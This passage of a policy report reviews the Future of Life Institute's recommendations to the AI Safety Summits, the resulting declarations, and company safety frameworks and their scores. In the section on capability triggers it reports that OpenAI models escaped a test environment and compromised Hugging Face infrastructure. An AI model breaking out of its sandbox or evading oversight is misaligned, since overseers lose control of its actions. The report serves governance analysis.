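# The Future of Life Institute's recommendations to the AI Safety Summits

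## The summits and the papers FLI wrote for them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 it has written policy papers for international summits where governments discuss frontier AI, their term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. FLI wanted governments to pass binding laws on frontier AI, have outside experts test companies' models, and set up an international agency.

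### From the pause letter to the summits

FLI dates from 2014. In 2017 it held a conference at Asilomar, California, which produced the Asilomar AI principles, an early attempt to set out how people should govern AI. *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026) says that the UN Secretary-General named FLI a "civil society co-champion for AI" in 2021 under a UN plan for digital cooperation. Imane Bello, who runs FLI's work on the summits, wrote all its summit papers from 2024 onwards.

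The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is best known for a letter it published on 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It added that if the labs did not pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

Further down, FLI listed seven things that developers and policymakers should put in place in the meantime: regulators for AI, tracking of capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Six months later, FLI included all of these in its first summit paper except watermarking and the institutions to cope with disruption.

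*Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, a Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter from the autumn of 2023, conceded that the labs had not paused and described an intensifying race between companies. The fallback was for governments to step in. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) quoted FLI's own line about this and thanked the British government for convening a meeting at which governments might do so. FLI's general case for the summits, in *AI Safety Summits*, is that competing companies are building systems which malicious groups could misuse and which could concentrate power in a few firms, and that only governments acting together can reduce those risks.

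### What governments adopted

A summit declaration is a political text that governments endorse at the end of a meeting. It creates no legal duties, and a government that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. A treaty binds states because they consent to it, usually by ratifying it at home, and because it sets out obligations they can hold each other to. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has no ratification clause, no body to check compliance and no penalty. Its verbs are soft ("resolve", "affirm", "encourage"), and the phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times in a short text. The nearest thing to a deadline is that the signatories "look forward to meeting again in 2024". The Paris text is no firmer. *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* (2025), from the Australian think tank Per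 Capita, calls it a statement of intent.

| Summit | Date | Host | Outcome document | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | UK | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 (leaders) | South Korea and UK | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent on AI safety science as its annex | 10 countries and the EU |
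| Seoul | 22 May 2024 (ministers) | South Korea and UK | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |

The UK also issued a *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) in its own name, so the other governments at Bletchley did not endorse it. At Seoul, 16 companies made voluntary pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) called these a "non-binding minimum standard".

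The two main Seoul texts are easy to confuse. Both appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. In general terms, it supports AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and calls for cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusivity. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the Ministerial Statement, which is more specific about danger. The ministers named two ways a model could pose severe risks, by helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and by evading human oversight, and said they planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe. A passage attributed to "Seoul" may therefore have the backing of eleven parties or twenty-eight.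 China, Brazil and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but neither Seoul text.

Sources give different numbers of signatories for the Paris declaration. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), which the French president's office issued on the summit's closing day, lists 60: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same list. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives the number of countries as 61. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists 73 entries, but these include the UN, the OECD, several NGOs and the company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia.

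Part of the difference, then, comes from who is counted as a signatory. Timing may explain some of the rest. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée said on the day that more countries could still sign. The Élysée's figure is the safest one for the closing day.

### The papers

FLI's first paper carries the date 10 September 2023, about seven weeks before Bletchley. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, was the contact for it. Its president, Max Tegmark, and executive director, Anthony Aguirre, signed the opening letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the minister for technology. The letter set three aims for the summit:

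1. a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks from AI are;
2. an explicit recognition that the problem is global and that some solutions need a unified global response;
3. an acceptance that governments must intervene urgently, with hard law where appropriate.

Hard law here means rules that a public authority can enforce.

A draft declaration for governments to sign follows the letter. Signatories would have agreed to meet every six months, spend more on safety research, write national AI safety strategies containing seven listed measures, set up a working group to design a global agency, and encourage companies to share information with a British government task force on advanced models. The paper then advises the UK, China, the EU and the US separately, proposes sessions for the programme, and ends with a post-summit roadmap and a list of twelve experts to consult. The roadmap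 contains most of the detail, including proposals for national agencies with enforcement powers and licences for large training runs.

The first session FLI proposed was about harm that simple algorithms had already done. The examples were Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients false debt notices, and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Sessions on catastrophic accidents and on misuse followed, with the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio as proposed speakers. In a later newsletter, FLI warned the organisers against letting technology companies write the legislation, turning the summit into a contest between the West and China, and looking only at existential threats or only at current events.

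The *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* followed on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, and FLI revised it on 6 November. It addresses lawmakers in general. One half is a table that compares rival proposals for governing AI and separates those with binding standards from those without. The other half is the SSP, FLI's own model for regulation, which sets legal requirements for each of four levels of AI system. FLI published the paper too late to shape the preparations for Bletchley, and it is more useful as a record of what FLI considered adequate regulation.

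FLI wrote only a short statement for Seoul. On 20 May, the day before the summit, Bello (2024) thanked the organisers and listed half a dozen suggestions in *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*. Her main request was that the AI safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator.

FLI wrote two papers for the Paris summit, both addressed to President Emmanuel Macron and his special envoy for the summit, Anne Bouverot. *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024) is from 26 November 2024. The final version, *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), is from 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The papers share much of their wording and the same structure: a letter from Tegmark and Aguirre, a review of progress since Bletchley, proposals for the programme, and separate advice for all governments,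 the French hosts, China, the EU's AI Office, the US, countries with emerging technological infrastructure, and the AI safety institutes.

The final paper also recommended that governments set a regular cadence for summits, because AI development cycles were getting shorter, and consider splitting future summits into two tracks. The first track would cover governance of general-purpose AI and mainly involve the countries with critical AI capabilities and their major companies. The second would explore broader public-interest uses. Bello took the two-track idea from a paper by the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford. The 2023 draft declaration had already asked for a regular cadence and specified six months, but the 2025 paper gave no interval.

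FLI's aims for Paris had three headings:

- Science: governments should share evidence on how severe the risks are, chiefly the risk of losing control of AI systems.
- Solutions: they should set up an international governance framework that the public sector leads, and keep the summit as the forum where all major governments, China included, discuss AI safety.
- Standards: they should make a strong political commitment to new safety standards worldwide.

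These headings don't include hard law, which was an explicit aim in 2023. Both papers still include it in the body, where Bello asks for countries outside the EU to put the companies' Seoul pledges "on a legislative footing". But the Paris papers' summaries of FLI's recommendations for Bletchley mention only the common understanding and the global response, not hard law. The papers give no reason for the change, though perhaps FLI was adjusting to a host that wanted a different kind of summit.

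### When a request counts as met

A request is met if governments or companies adopted its substance, either in a summit text or in later practice. It is partly met if they adopted a weaker version, or one that covers fewer countries or companies than FLI wanted, and unmet if it appears in neither the texts nor later practice. Later practice counts because the summit texts are not binding, and a government can endorse a sentence without acting on it or pass a law that no declaration mentioned.

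By this test, FLI's first two aims for Bletchley were met. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, and they called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". FLI had less success with its third aim. The signatories called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of actions to address them, but on regulation they only asked countries to consider an approach that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". FLI had also made a smaller request, which succeeded, that the British hosts keep autonomous weapons off the agenda because a treaty process was emerging elsewhere. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention them, and a note to the Paris statement, which Digital Watch reproduces, restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

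A match between a summit outcome and an FLI recommendation is weak evidence that FLI influenced the outcome. When FLI wrote its paper for Bletchley, the British government had already announced five ambitions for the summit, including a shared understanding of the risks. The government also told the UK Parliament that it had gathered views from hundreds of UK stakeholders before the summit.

Seoul shows how misleading a match in wording can be. Bello's statement said safety research should be "a key element in furthering responsible AI innovation"; the leaders' Statement of Intent calls safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation". The phrase "credible external evaluations" appears in both her statement and the Ministerial Statement. But she published a day before the leaders met and already knew the title of the annex, so she had most likely seen drafts and was endorsing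 them. The two requests with no equivalent in the Seoul texts, binding guardrails and a coordinator for the institutes, look like FLI's own additions, and the governments adopted neither at the summit.

In Paris, too, the governments' statement rests on science, solutions and standards, which FLI also used as headings. FLI had taken them, as it acknowledged, from a speech by Macron. FLI published its final paper on 6 February. The next day, the Council of the European Union sent the statement to national delegations as a text "to be adopted" (*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025), so the late additions to FLI's paper had even less chance of influencing it. The interim paper, ten weeks earlier, would have had a better chance.

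Other organisations also asked for similar measures. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, called in its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* for biannual summits and a ban on openly releasing any model whose training took 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) or more. In its 2023 paper, FLI had asked for a meeting every six months and for limits on open release based on what a model can do. If governments had adopted either measure, both organisations could have claimed credit. FLI does make such claims. In her Seoul statement, Bello wrote that the EU's AI Act covers foundation models, the large models on which many AI products run, "thanks in large part" to advocacy by FLI and others. That may be right, but FLI has an interest in saying so, and confirming it would require drafts or testimony from the people who negotiated the law.

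## Binding safety standards and national regulators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had three aims for the Bletchley summit. Governments did least about binding law, the aim FLI had worked out in most detail. In September 2023, FLI put seven national measures into its draft declaration and explained them, along with several more, in its post-summit roadmap.

### From the data centre to withdrawal

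The roadmap goes topic by topic. A developer would meet the measures in roughly this order:

1. Governments map the large concentrations of AI chips on their territory and the supply chains behind them. Training the most capable systems takes giant data centres with several thousand cutting-edge chips, and FLI thought this the easiest place for a government to intervene.
2. Developers report large training runs.
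3. Developers apply for a licence before starting such a run, and show that they are taking the required precautions.
4. Before release, the developer and independent auditors test the model for dangerous capabilities, controllability and ethical alignment. The results feed into a risk assessment.
5. Standard protocols determine how widely the developer may release the model, from publishing it in full to not deploying it at all. If the model fails its audit, the government prohibits deployment.
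6. Monitoring continues after release. If upgrades change the model's abilities significantly, the developer repeats the risk assessment.
7. If the model shows unacceptably dangerous behaviour, the developer must withdraw it immediately.

The early steps rely on computing power because a government can count chips before a model exists. The later steps rely on audits because the model's abilities can't be tested until someone has trained it.

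Licensing and the ban on models that fail their audit appear only in the roadmap. Governments that signed the draft declaration would have agreed to monitor large holdings of chips and to require audits, but not to license anything. FLI didn't say how large a training run must be to need a licence.

FLI wanted each country to set up a national AI agency to run the system, with the power to start enforcement action. National authorities would require private auditors to examine the most capable models, with limits on conflicts of interest. Companies would have to keep governments informed about their development work and computing use, and give them early access to models for testing. FLI also wanted countries to adapt their liability law to AI, reasoning that company leaders take fewer risks if they may have to pay for the damage.

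FLI recommended limits on open release because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and alter them, and nobody can withdraw the model. FLI pointed out that training takes enormous computing power, but consumer hardware can be enough to adapt a finished model for cyberattacks or for designing pathogens. It wanted the restrictions to start at capability thresholds, so weaker models could stay open, but it didn't say what those thresholds should be.

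### The Safety Standards Policy

Seven weeks later, FLI supplied some of the missing numbers in its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), which sorts AI systems into four levels. FLI based the capability descriptions for the first three on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary company safety framework, but wanted governments to enforce the policy's duties by law. It called for an immediate pause, lasting until they did, on all systems that fell short of the standards.

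| Level | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| 2 | None | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine | Register with the national authority | Pass safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
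| 3 | 10^26 FLOP | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy, or "very capable" under the draft EU AI Act | Get the national authority to approve a safety plan | Get national authorities wherever people can use the model to approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set limit |
| 4 | 10^27 FLOP | Potential to enable artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI defines as expert-level performance on all economically valuable cognitive tasks | Get an international agency to approve a safety plan | Get the agency to certify a formal proof that the model meets its safety specifications |

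Either training compute or ability is enough to place a model in a higher level. If a company trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and the result is mediocre, no more useful to a would-be bomb-maker than a search engine, its ability alone would put it in level 2, but its training compute puts it in level 3.

The company must get its home authority to approve a safety plan before training starts. Before release, it must estimate the probability of various harms, including harms from people who deliberately attack or misuse the model. It submits this assessment to the authorities of every country where the model will be available, so a worldwide launch could need dozens of approvals. The burden of proof is on the company, as it is on a drug maker before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and government-appointed experts judge the evidence. The company is also liable for harm that the model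 or anything derived from it contributes to, even if someone stole the weights.

A weak model should pass, but it isn't clear how anyone would calculate the risk. FLI took the idea from aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where engineers and doctors can draw on long records of failures. There is no comparable record of catastrophic harm from AI, and FLI did not specify the permitted level of risk.

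Level 4 is harder still to meet because it requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification. Engineers use this method for microchips and small critical programs, and it might work for some of what FLI listed, such as the access controls in the software around a model. But the company would also have to prove "alignment with human values", which nobody has managed to write as a mathematical specification. Without that specification, better proof software wouldn't help, so for now level 4 would work as a ban on deployment.

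FLI's paper ends by calling for a stop to training ever-larger models until they meet reasonable standards. Until the international agency exists, level 4 systems would need approval from the UN Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the UK and the US each have a veto.

Outsiders cannot say exactly how many models now exceed the compute triggers, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Estimates generally put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, above 10^26 FLOP, and the strongest models of late 2026 very probably exceed that too. There is no reliable count of models above 10^27 FLOP.

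The capability triggers are easier to judge. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Models that can do this surely have the "low-level autonomous capabilities" of level 3, whatever their training compute. Level 4 includes systems that could enable AGI "in combination with other available techniques", wording loose enough to cover a good coding model that helps its developer build its next model.

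### The scorecard

The other half of the paper compares 17 proposals for governing AI on 12 yes-or-no criteria. One is whether a proposal contains any specific safety measures, even voluntary ones. Six cover binding rules on registration, third-party audits, the burden of proof, numerical risk limits, liability and compute caps. Three cover whether the proposal avoids exempting open-source models, large language models and military AI. The last two are whether it calls for an international regulator and whether it avoids advocating that AI replace humanity.

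FLI printed no totals, but it gave its own SSP 11 of 12 ticks, leaving out only the one for a cap on compute. It gave the compromise version of the EU AI Act eight and Anthropic's policy five. Only "Shut it All Down", an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, received all 12.

That result shows the main weakness of the design, which measures how strict a proposal is but not its cost, its feasibility or the chance that a legislature would pass it. FLI also chose the criteria and graded its own entry. Some ticks are easy to earn. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" gets one for not wanting machines to replace people, and Anthropic's policy gets three for having no exemptions, although it is not legally binding.

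### What FLI asked for after Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* comes closest to FLI's seven measures in its promise to build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". FLI wanted every signatory to adopt the same list, but "respective" lets each government write its own, and the declaration adds that approaches may differ with national circumstances. It also mentions company transparency, evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise, which partly meet FLI's requests for standards and research. It does not include mandatory audits, monitoring of compute, liability or limits on open release.

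At Seoul, Bello shortened the request to "compatible binding guardrails to address AI safety risks". Under this wording, countries would write separate rules that would only need to fit together. The governments still did not adopt it.

For the Paris summit, Bello asked countries outside the EU to turn the Seoul pledges into law. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to write and publish their own safety frameworks focused on severe risks. A law that made the pledges compulsory would force a company to have a plan and publish it. This is a weaker requirement than the SSP, under which a government would have to approve the plan before training could begin.

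The Paris paper still includes audits and red lines, but it drops licences for training runs, compute monitoring, changes to liability law, limits on open release and the automatic ban on a model that fails its audit. FLI did not abandon all of these proposals elsewhere. Its *Policy and Research* page lists a July 2026 paper on holding AI companies accountable for catastrophic harm.

### The case against early rules

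Six days before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the UK would not "rush to regulate". He argued that Britain should presume in favour of innovation and that nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet fully understand. He agreed with FLI that companies should not judge the safety of their own models. But he wanted the government to learn to test models before regulating them, and he announced an AI safety institute to do this. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he presented an agreement between governments and companies to test new models together before release. The agreement was voluntary, unlike the audits FLI had recommended.

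On the day Sunak gave the first speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called his view of the science "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), and said it ignored years of research on how AI works and how to reduce its harms. FLI had anticipated the argument in September, when it told governments not to let AI's apparent complexity stop them from acting, because many useful measures are technology-neutral.

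A government can make companies register training runs, report incidents or pay for damage without a theory of neural networks. Sunak's objection is strong against setting a numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe or certifying a proof of safety, because those measures do require such a theory.

In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance objected to excessive AI regulation on economic grounds, warning that it "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*). He also said that overregulation would deter innovators from taking necessary risks (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*). President Trump had by then repealed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which FLI's scorecard had credited with a registration requirement. The US and the UK both declined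 to sign the summit's statement, though the British government said it did so because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on national security.

FLI argues that safety rules protect an industry from its own disasters. Its 2023 paper opens with Stuart Russell's remark that Chernobyl destroyed lives and also decimated the global nuclear industry. Bello added in 2025 that people who don't trust AI will be slower to adopt it. The SSP cites the US regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors as proof that binding standards and innovation can coexist. The reactor regulator is an awkward example because many critics blame it for how few reactors the US has built.

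The US government has since moved away from Vance's position. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) says that a bill requiring government approval before an advanced model's release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Defenders of open models objected to who would benefit from binding standards. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in the week of the Bletchley summit, rejects the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society. Its signatories argue that public access lets independent researchers find flaws, helps regulators monitor large systems and lowers barriers for new companies. They concede that people can abuse open models, but say the same is true of closed ones. More than 1,800 people have signed, including Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch of the French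 company Mistral.

Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) extends the objection to licensing. It quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expected licences for large language models to concentrate the industry further and perhaps worsen the risks.

The concentration argument works well against licences, because a large company can absorb the cost of an application more easily than a university can. It works less well against a capability threshold that exempts most open models. The comparison with closed models also leaves out a developer's ability to shut down a closed model after discovering a problem. The SSP's liability rule may be the bigger threat to openness. Anyone who published a model above level 1 would be liable for harm to which any later modification contributed, and few volunteers or small firms could accept that liability.

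Anne Bouverot, later Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, was another signatory. This may help explain why FLI didn't ask for limits on open release in its Paris papers, though FLI has not said so.

### Laws outside the summits

The EU introduced binding rules through ordinary legislation, the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of FLI's trigger for level 3. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and its safety chapter requires signatories to have a safety framework of the kind companies had promised at Seoul, almost exactly as Bello had asked.

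Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%", August 2026). The market restrictions resemble the last step of FLI's sequence, but developers in the EU do not need a licence to train a model or approval to release it.

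The July escape was an early test of incident reporting. OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office and the public, though this doesn't establish whether the Act required it to. LawAI contrasts OpenAI's disclosure with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, drew objections over its effect on open models. Mozilla (2024) warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem when the legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as FLI's level 3. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose how they assessed a new model's risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not let the state refuse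 a release. SB 53 comes close to writing the Seoul pledges into law, as Bello requested, but is much weaker than the SSP.

Congress has passed nothing comparable, but its proposals became much stricter during 2026. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill provided for independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, and aimed partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

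By December there were three major proposals, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model. FLI had wanted licences earlier, before training.
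- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

Together, these contain more of FLI's 2023 list than any summit text. Their prospects depend partly on the new Congress, with Democrats taking control of both chambers in January 2027. Democratic leaders want a bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive.

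Anthropic, which FLI criticised in 2023 for relying on self-regulation, has also supported binding standards. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes independent evaluators, security for model weights and a government power to block deployment. Quartz (2026) reported that the company proposed fines linked to global revenue as well.

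In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. FLI's roadmap already included the first two. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, which would serve much of the same purpose as FLI's licences. Embedded evaluators go further than the outside auditors FLI had in mind, and the speed limits address a danger that FLI's 2023 list doesn't mention. The five principles don't include liability or limits on open release.

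FLI and Amodei still disagree about a pause. FLI wanted a pause on every system that failed its standards until adequate laws were in place. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and wants developers to slow down instead.

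## Company safety plans, outside testing and red lines

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) told the British government in 2023 that AI's society-wide risks could not be managed through voluntary guidelines. It still asked each summit host to obtain voluntary steps from the companies. FLI wanted companies to submit their safety plans before the Bletchley summit so that other governments could examine them. For Seoul, it asked for credible external evaluations of advanced models, and for Paris, public safety frameworks and a commitment to independent verification.

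### Plans and testing at Bletchley

Seven companies met the first request and made their plans public, though FLI had asked only that other governments see them. The UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023) page links to policies from Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company covered the same nine topics, including red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws), security for model weights, and "responsible capability scaling", which means adding safeguards as models become more capable. Mistral and xAI took part in the summit's session on testing, but the page has no policy from either.

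The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement from that session, which brought together ten countries, the EU and the main developers. The governments recognised that they had an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models developed in their countries. Testers would examine models before and after release for dangers to national security, public safety and society. The governments also planned to share the results, where safe, with other countries where the model would be used.

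The statement gives developers a responsibility to test their own models, but it doesn't require them to give governments access to any model, or specify how early or complete that access should be. British officials described the deal in stronger terms. The government told the UK Parliament that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and it welcomed commitments to let the new AI Safety Institute test them before release. Sunak spoke of deepening the UK's "privileged access". The companies may well have meant to keep these commitments, but without published terms outsiders could not tell whether they did.

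For the Seoul summit, Bello asked for credible external evaluations of advanced models "developed or used" in each country. In the Ministerial Statement, ministers recognised only a role in "promoting" such evaluations, and only for models developed in their own countries that could pose severe risks, according to the text published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This was a weaker undertaking than at Bletchley, where governments had said they would see that testing happened. Because the statement covers only domestically developed models, a country without a frontier developer has nothing to test under it, even if it endorsed the statement, as Chile and Kenya did.

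### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies' own pledges at Seoul were more specific. Each signatory promised to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and explain how it chose them;
3. say how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights from theft;
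4. decide in advance what to do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
5. publish a safety framework containing all this before the Paris summit, and report publicly on how it was carrying the framework out.

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen. It sets its threshold at "meaningful help to someone without laboratory training". In tests, volunteers with the model do much better than volunteers without it, so the company adds filters to block requests for this kind of help and tests again. It can release the model if the filters work, but must hold it back if people keep getting round them.

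In this example, the company alone decides what counts as meaningful help, how to test for it and whether the filters are good enough. Signatories agreed to take advice on thresholds from their home governments, but again only "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks.

In its Paris paper, FLI called for the frameworks to be published. The promise to hold back a model resembles the ban FLI proposed in 2023 on models that fail an audit, but each company sets its own thresholds, no outside auditor has to verify anything, and no regulator can punish a company that breaks its word.

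### What the companies published

Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* at the summit. By 7 February 2025, the UK had added 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia, bringing the total to 20.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve signatories had published frameworks. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung, both original signatories, are on neither list. xAI released its final framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

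The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, then scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This makes the second Seoul promise hard to check, because outsiders can't tell whether a risk is "intolerable" if the company hasn't said what it tolerates. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

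SaferAI based these scores only on what the frameworks contained, so they don't measure how safe the companies are. A company could score well without following its framework, or badly despite being careful, because its document was short. SaferAI also compared a young industry with industries that have had decades to develop their procedures, and it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

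xAI shows how far documents and conduct can diverge. It promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, a month later, contained no such thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than the frameworks. FLI collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, including safety benchmarks, whistleblower protection and military work. It also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. FLI then averaged their grades.

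| Company | Seoul signatory | Published framework | SaferAI score | FLI grade for framework | FLI overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | – | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | D | F |
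| DeepSeek | No | No | – | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | – | F | F |

FLI has an interest in the results, because it campaigns for binding rules and bad grades help that campaign. It also chose the indicators and the reviewers, who include Stuart Russell, whom its 2023 paper proposed as a speaker. Two of the 37 indicators measure cooperation with FLI itself: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The framework grades are also not a fully independent check on SaferAI's scores, because FLI gave its reviewers SaferAI's indicators and evidence.

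According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the Index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised. FLI's bias also matters little when the question is whether a framework exists. The Index includes only seven of the 20 signatories, so it doesn't provide an updated count for all of them.

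### Weaker pledges and paid testers

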